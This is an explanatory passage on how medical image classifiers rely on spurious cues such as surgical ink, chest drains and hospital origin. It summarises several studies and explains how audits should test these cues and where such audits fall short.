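Surgeons often mark the skin in ink around a mole they plan to remove. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested whether these markings affect a neural network for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The network was approved as a medical device for the European market and had been trained on more than 120,000 magnified photographs of skin growths.

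The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without violet surgical ink on the skin. They also cropped the ink out of the marked photographs. The table converts their percentages to counts of moles and melanomas.

| Photographs | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Harmless moles called melanoma (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
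| With the ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Without ink, the network correctly classified 90 of the harmless moles. Adding ink changed its answer to "melanoma" for at least 41 of those, or 46%. Ink was therefore sufficient for the wrong diagnosis in those cases, which makes it a harmful feature. The network didn't need ink to detect melanomas, since it detected 22 of the 23 without it. This is the reverse of the tennis racket classifier's reliance on people.

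The experiment is an unusually good insertion test because real ink on real skin leaves no pasted edges and the mole stays the same. Comparing the violet ink with another colour would show whether the violet matters or whether any drawing has the same effect. Cropping is harder to interpret because it left fewer false alarms than there had been in the photographs without ink. It must have helped in some other way too, perhaps by removing other surroundings or making the mole larger in the image. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned the association because ink was more common in the melanoma training photographs.

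The AUC fell by less than 0.05, while false alarms more than tripled. The AUC compares the scores of marked melanomas with those of marked moles, so if the ink raises both, their order changes little. A doctor who uses a fixed threshold still gets many more false alarms. In a clinic with marked moles and unmarked melanomas, the AUC would probably fall further, because the ink would raise only the scores of the harmless moles.

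Winkler and colleagues later tested scale bars, the small rulers that show a mole's size. According to the abstract, reprinted in Physician's Weekly, four of the bars significantly increased false alarms. With those four, the network correctly cleared between 0% and 43.9% of the harmless growths, depending on the bar; at 0%, it called them all melanoma. These bars were therefore also enough to cause a false diagnosis. None of the bars significantly changed the share of melanomas that the network detected.

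### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A network can learn to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by the patient's chest drain, as in Murali and colleagues' experiment. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. He then recorded which test X-rays with a collapsed lung showed a drain.

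About 80% of the collapsed-lung cases had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 for those cases and 0.77 for cases without a drain. It did worse on the more dangerous cases, since an untreated collapse can be fatal, whereas a treated one is usually harmless. The overall AUC of 0.87 doesn't show this difference. It is also lower than the other two figures suggest. If all three used the same X-rays of patients without the condition, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of 0.94 and 0.77, or about 0.91, so the comparison groups probably differed.

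These results suggest that the network needs the drain to detect some collapsed lungs. They don't prove it, because untreated collapses may also be smaller or harder to see. They also don't show that a drain alone is enough for the network to report a collapsed lung. Testing that would require measuring how often it reports one in patients who have a drain but no collapse.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) comes closer to that test. It reports that a network gave a higher probability of a collapsed lung when there was a drain, both in patients with the condition and in those without it. The drain thus seems to raise the score even without a collapsed lung, but a higher score does not necessarily change the diagnosis. However, among patients without the condition, the groups that the network classified worst had fewer drains than average. If drains caused most of the false alarms, one would expect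 these groups to have more.

Incorrect labels can also hide errors caused by spurious features. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some ChestX-ray14 images taken after treatment still carry a positive label. If the lung has already re-expanded, the X-ray shows the drain but no collapsed lung, and a classifier that answers "pneumothorax" because of the drain is scored as correct. To avoid relying on such labels alone, the study repeats its main test on a dataset in which a radiologist outlined every collapsed lung.

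Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, fitted a simple classifier to an existing X-ray network's internal features. They used 1,152 X-rays, half showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and half showing neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the classifier on 100 patients: 25 with both, 25 with only a collapsed lung, 25 with only a drain, and 25 with neither.

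The classifier was right about only 33.3% of patients in the combination it handled worst, compared with 56.0% for the same type of classifier trained on balanced data. Guessing would give 50%, so the presence or absence of a drain probably decided most of the answers in that combination. But worst-group accuracy doesn't show which combination it was. Errors on patients with only a drain would show that a drain is enough for the classifier to diagnose a collapsed lung, while errors on patients with only a collapsed lung would show that it needs a drain to make the diagnosis.

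The experiment is also small and artificial. Each combination has 25 patients, so one patient changes the accuracy for that combination by four percentage points. As with the wolves and huskies, the researchers deliberately made the cue a perfect predictor. Their result shows what a classifier can learn from such data, but not how often classifiers in hospitals make the same mistake.

### Hospitals and pneumonia

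A cue can also be spread over the whole image, as with the pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital. The original study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

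A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from both hospitals combined. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861, because most patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most without it came from the NIH. Within a single hospital, where this difference can't help, the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It was 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

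Another network identified the source hospital of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right were a strong clue, but covering them wouldn't have hidden the source hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per X-ray were individually enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

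To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the rates at the two hospitals varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
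| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did at the two hospitals they were trained on, but they didn't improve in Indiana. The AUC there appears to fall, though the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays showed pneumonia.

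This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue and that part of their test score depended on it. It doesn't show that the cue alone is enough to produce a diagnosis, since Zech and colleagues didn't measure how often a healthy patient's X-ray would change to "pneumonia" if it looked as though it came from Mount Sinai. With a fixed threshold, we would expect more false alarms at the hospital with more pneumonia and more missed cases at the one with less.

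Testing at another hospital exposes this kind of cue because the link between hospital and disease changes. It may not expose a reliance on chest drains, since doctors everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs. Zech and colleagues warn that a network that relies on such a cue may work well at new hospitals and still be of little use. For example, it might miss a collapsed lung in an emergency department because nobody has inserted a drain yet.

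Sometimes researchers find only a correlation between a feature and a class. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* checked the origins of a collection of retina photographs in seven categories. All the images of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, came from a source with images 1,024 pixels wide, while the others were 512 pixels wide. Width alone was enough to tell whether an image belonged to the diabetic retinopathy class for 11,221 of 11,223 images. This makes a high test score impossible to interpret, but it doesn't show that any network used the width or some trace of it, such as a difference in sharpness. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* recommends looking for such hidden cues when a classifier gets a perfect score on a small collection.

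### What an audit should report

Before anyone relies on a classifier, an audit should test its cues separately from its overall accuracy. For the biologist's classifier, the main results might look like this:

| What to report | Invented results for the feeder |
|---|---|
| Cues searched for | Feeders, red flowers and garden fences, from neural PCA and a review of errors |
| False positives on cue-only images | 70% with a feeder, 0% with neither a feeder nor a hummingbird |
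| Missed hummingbirds | 0% with a feeder, 20% without |
| Insertion into bee photographs | "Hummingbird" for 29% with a feeder, 3% with a neutral patch and 60% with a hummingbird |
| Cue-only images in use | 1% of all photographs |

The audit should also list the cues that turned out to be harmless and explain how people looked for cues. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three methods. Experts can list important subgroups in advance, but they will miss any they don't think of. They can also review the classifier's errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare pattern. Or a program can group images by their internal features and look for groups with many errors. For collapsed lungs, this produced one group with few errors, in which 84% of the patients had a drain, and one with many errors, in which 17% did. The method failed to separate out bone X-rays with metal implants, which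 made up 26% of one group and 29% of the other.

A language model can help with the search. Fel and colleagues split their network's internal features into 12,288 simpler ones, kept the 120 that best separated patients with and without a collapsed lung, and asked a language model which of these looked spurious. Without any labels for drains, it picked out features for drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and the edges of the image. Like heatmaps, this method only suggests candidates, and someone still has to test whether the classifier depends on them.

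An audit should report false positives and misses separately because they can have different causes. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of breast X-rays, found that dense breast tissue affected false positives but had no significant association with misses, while distortions in the tissue's structure raised the risk of a miss. Neither feature is spurious, but a single error rate would hide the same kind of difference between spurious cues.

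Measuring either rate requires a record of which images show the cue. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* makes a similar point about subgroups of patients and scanners, and notes that the US Food and Drug Administration considers performance on subgroups when deciding on approval. For a classifier that detects collapsed lungs, someone would need to record which patients have a drain, both among those with the condition and those without it. The images that show only the cue should be a random sample from the place where the classifier will be used, unlike those in Spurious ImageNet.

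The insertion results should include both control patches, as in the table.

The same classifier could be acceptable in one hospital department and unsafe in another, because a high false-positive rate matters more where cue-only images are common. On a ward where many patients keep a drain after the lung has re-expanded, false positives are the greater concern. In an emergency department where few patients have a drain yet, the miss rate without a drain matters more.

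### What a clean audit cannot show

Finding no errors on a small set of images doesn't prove that a cue is harmless. If a classifier gets all of 75 randomly chosen cue-only images right, the true error rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/75}$, or about 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 1,000 images of empty feeders would produce about 40 false alarms, compared with the biologist's 90 correct detections. Lowering the upper limit to 0.5% would take about 600 images without an error.

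A clean audit also covers only the cues that someone tested. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that audits based on recorded attributes, such as age or sex, can't detect failures caused by image properties that nobody recorded. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's X-rays were stored with black and white reversed. A network could perfectly distinguish emergency department X-rays from inpatient ones, and the two groups had different pneumonia rates, but Zech and colleagues noticed the reversal only when they inspected the images manually.

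Grouping images by their internal features doesn't fully solve this problem. The 2026 study argues that training tends to make networks discard differences that don't matter for the task, so images with the same hidden defect may not form a group. Networks don't always discard such differences. The hospital accounted for more of the variation in the internal features that Zech and colleagues examined than pneumonia did. But an auditor can't know in advance which differences a network has kept.

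The results can also go out of date even if the classifier doesn't change. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that new treatments can change how medical images look and make an existing list of subgroups obsolete. If a hospital starts using a drain that looks different on an X-ray, it has to collect images of patients who have that drain but no collapsed lung, and test the classifier again.
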